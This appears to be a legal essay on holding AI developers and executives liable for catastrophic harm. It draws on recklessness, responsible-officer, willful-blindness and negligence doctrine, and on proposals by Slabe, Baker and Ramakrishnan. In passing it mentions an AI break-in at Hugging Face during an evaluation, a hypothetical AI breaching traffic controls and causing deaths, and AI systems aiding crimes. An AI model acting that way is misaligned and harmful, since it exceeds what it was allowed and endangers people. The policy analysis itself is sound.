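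*People v. Knoller*, in which two dogs killed a neighbor, shows that a murder conviction can depend on how likely the defendant must know death to be. According to Just Security, the trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he thought Marjorie Knoller had to know there was a high probability that someone would die. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that disregarding a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less". The trial court later reinstated the murder conviction. Under the first judge's standard, an owner who thought her dogs would probably never kill anyone could not have been guilty of murder, even if she had ignored many warnings.

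Prosecutors have had less success against companies that make dangerous products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

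These outcomes suggest that recklessness charges work best against the person closest to the harm. Knoller was holding the leashes, and the backup driver was sitting in the car. An AI executive is more like one of Ford's managers, who made a decision about thousands of products, most of which never hurt anyone. She could also argue that a customer chose to commit the killings, a defense Ford did not have. Courts sometimes treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, though less often when the defendant could foresee it.

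Recklessness still requires awareness of the risk, so it does not cover an executive whose company kept her from suspecting anything. It can also discourage testing, because an executive who runs a test, learns of a 5 percent risk and releases the model anyway may be reckless, while one who never thought of the risk cannot be.

### Officers who did not know

Food and drug law comes closest to making an executive's ignorance irrelevant. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a Buffalo company that repackaged other firms' drugs. The company had shipped some adulterated or misbranded drugs, and the statute did not require proof that Dotterweich knew about the violation. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

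John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the following year. Park said he had assigned subordinates he trusted to fix the problem, but he was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. The Court allowed one defense, that the officer was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park bore considerable blame, since the trouble in Philadelphia had already given him a reason to doubt his subordinates.

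Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son, ran an Iowa egg company called Quality Egg. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Prosecutors agreed that they had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. But the company's hens and barns had repeatedly tested positive for salmonella, and according to the trial judge, it had not tested its eggs or diverted them from the market before July 2010. He sentenced each man to three months in jail.

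In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences by two votes to one. The majority thought they had been negligent themselves, so it was not jailing them simply for what their employees had done. Judge Beam, dissenting, objected to imprisoning people without proof of a guilty mind. The facts resemble a decision to skip a capability test more closely than those of most willful blindness cases, because the company had warning signs and did not run the test that would have shown whether its product was dangerous.

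Under this kind of liability, an executive cannot plead ignorance, so she has a good reason to find out. Having subordinates keep bad news from her doesn't protect her if she had the power to prevent the violation. But this liability applies only where a statute creates a crime without a mental element, and no such statute exists for AI models. The Supreme Court has also largely confined it to regulatory crimes with modest penalties, as Slabe notes. A legislature could perhaps use it to punish releasing a model without a required test, but courts would probably resist if the penalty were ten years in prison.

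### Definitions written into statutes

Legislatures can also define knowledge themselves, which answers the objection that judges are rewriting the law. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits bribing foreign officials, including through a middleman if the person paying him knows where the money will go. The original Act also covered people who had "reason to know", which is close to negligence. Congress removed those words in 1988 and added a definition of knowledge that closely follows the high-probability rule in the *Model Penal Code*, including its exception for someone who actually believes the fact is not true.

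Prosecutors used the Act against Frederic Bourke, the co-founder of a handbag company, who had invested in a plan to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. The plan's organizer was bribing Azerbaijani officials. In a recorded phone call, Bourke had wondered whether bribery was going on, and he had helped set up separate companies that would shield American investors from liability. A jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to a year and a day, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2011. The trial judge mentioned deliberate avoidance in the jury instruction, even though the statutory definition does not include it.

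A definition like this one does little for prosecutors except when an executive was almost sure of a fact but did nothing in particular to avoid confirming it. The high-probability rule applies only to circumstances, and the Act requires near certainty about results. A 5 percent suspicion meets neither standard.

Some states have gone further. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quotes an Ohio statute that treats a person as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and "fails to make inquiry". That wording would settle the disagreement between the Seventh and Ninth Circuits in the prosecutor's favor. Minnesota's definition for environmental crimes, which Simons quotes, allows proof of knowledge from "affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information" and does not mention high probability. A prosecutor could try to use similar language against an executive who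 designed her company's reporting lines to keep bad news from her, although a court might still require that she had some suspicion.

The Commission's own draft would have lowered the required level of suspicion by letting a court treat a person as knowing a fact if she was merely reckless about it and failed to investigate in order to avoid criminal liability. The Commission reasoned, again following Luban, that people can screen themselves from unlikely facts as well as likely ones. Under this rule, an executive who thought there was a 5 percent chance that a model had a catastrophic capability, and skipped the test so that she could deny knowing, might count as knowing about it, but an executive who skipped the test to save money would not. Yet the first executive thought the model was probably harmless, so calling her state of mind "knowledge" is much less accurate than it is for a courier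 who is 90 percent sure.

The False Claims Act, which counts recklessness as knowledge, would reach more cases. If the executive who signed the certificate had seen a forecast of 30 percent, willful blindness would not have applied, but her company might have had to pay three times the government's losses. Congress could accept such a broad definition more easily because the Act is civil and carries no prison time.

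### Negligence

Negligence covers the executive who never suspected anything, if a reasonable person in her position would have. The test is what she should have found out, so a system that keeps her uninformed is evidence against her. The severity of the possible harm can also matter, since a reasonable person takes more care when thousands of lives are at stake.

The Clean Water Act shows how far criminal negligence can extend. Edward Hanousek supervised track work for a railroad near Skagway, Alaska. In 1994 a contractor's backhoe operator struck an uncovered section of an oil pipeline, and heating oil ran into the Skagway River. Hanousek was off duty at home. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison, then six months in a halfway house. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence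 was enough to convict, whereas the *Model Penal Code* would have required a gross departure from reasonable care.

Many people find it unfair to imprison someone for a danger he did not notice. Hanousek could at least have known that a backhoe can rupture a pipeline. Jurors would have much more trouble deciding what a reasonable AI developer would have foreseen about a new model, because testing methods change every few months and companies disagree about which tests are worth running. They would also be judging after the disaster, when almost any danger looks obvious.

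These objections are weaker in civil law, where negligent defendants pay damages rather than go to prison. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it lets courts consider the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. He would also let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a stricter model bill, under which frontier developers would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of how careful they had been or what their executives had suspected.

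### Slabe's corporate offense

Slabe thinks civil damages are not enough, because they move money between two parties without any declaration that anybody did wrong. In August 2026 he proposed a new crime for companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused, or materially assisted or encouraged, harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use, so the offense would cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

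Slabe describes this as negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. He took the structure from British offenses of failing to prevent a crime, such as the bribery offense in force since 2011. Prosecutors would not have to show what any executive believed, so a company could not protect itself by keeping its managers ignorant. It would also have a strong reason to test, since a company that never looked for a danger could hardly prove it had taken reasonable precautions against it. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it built a compliance program.

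The reversed burden can be hard on small firms, as a British case shows. Skansen, a small London firm that refurbished offices, discovered in 2014 that a former manager had arranged bribes to win a contract. Its new chief executive reported them to the police. The firm argued that its financial controls and general policies were adequate for a business of about 30 people, but a jury convicted it in 2018. By then it had stopped trading and had no money to pay a fine. A start-up with a good safety culture but poor records might also struggle to prove that it took care, while a large laboratory could produce thousands of pages of evidence.

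The offense would also not apply to the executive herself. Slabe argues that convicting a company still affects the people behind it by putting shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. That is a weaker threat than jail, and a very rich company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, similarly proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. According to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), the proposal would target companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state. The emphasis on control resembles the reasoning in *Park*, applied to companies.

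### Baker's drunk drivers

The economist Dean Baker wants to threaten AI executives with personal prosecution. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), he argues that state prosecutors could use existing laws against them if, for example, an AI system broke into a city's traffic controls and caused fatal crashes. He compares executives who press ahead without safeguards to drunk drivers, who know they are greatly increasing the chance of an accident. In his view, both are risking other people's lives, and the executives are doing it for money.

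The drunk-driving comparison covers something that willful blindness leaves out, which is taking an unjustifiable risk that will probably cause no harm. The law punishes a drunk driver even though he will probably get home without hitting anyone and may sincerely expect to. But drunk driving is a crime even when there is no accident, whereas Baker mostly discusses what should happen after a disaster. Drunk-driving laws also set a limit, usually a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, so drivers can know in advance what is illegal. "Without appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and Congress or a state would have to define it before people could fairly go to prison for it.

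Drunk-driving law also penalizes people who refuse to find out. States can suspend the license of a driver who declines a breath test, and in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) the Supreme Court allowed them to make it a crime to refuse one after a lawful arrest. Because the law treats the refusal itself as a wrong, a prosecutor does not have to prove that the driver believed he was drunk.

### Honest error and useful work

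Opponents worry that these standards would punish people for reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Simons cites Sarch's example of a drug company that declines to study a possible risk to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from the many who need it. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, and the company seems less blameworthy than one that sells the drug knowing that it will badly harm some patients. An AI developer might make the same argument against delaying a model that helps doctors or finds software flaws. The argument is good when a test would take a year, but much less convincing when it would take a week and cost a tiny part of the model's revenue.

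Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for a similar reason. Society loses little if the law deters some shipments of nuclear waste, but AI has so many useful applications that convicting careful developers along with careless ones would discourage work people want. So he includes the due diligence defense.

A more surprising objection is that liability may reduce testing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual view that companies will look for risks before release if they must pay for harm afterward. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of civil liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since what they find may become evidence against them. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the liability standard. A company that must pay for any catastrophe benefits from finding dangers it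 can fix, while one that is liable only for risks it knew about may be better off not looking.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI. He wants regulation in advance, under which the government or neutral experts would make sure developers properly investigate their models' risks. Executives, who have the most to gain from not knowing what tests would show, would then have less control over whether to test.
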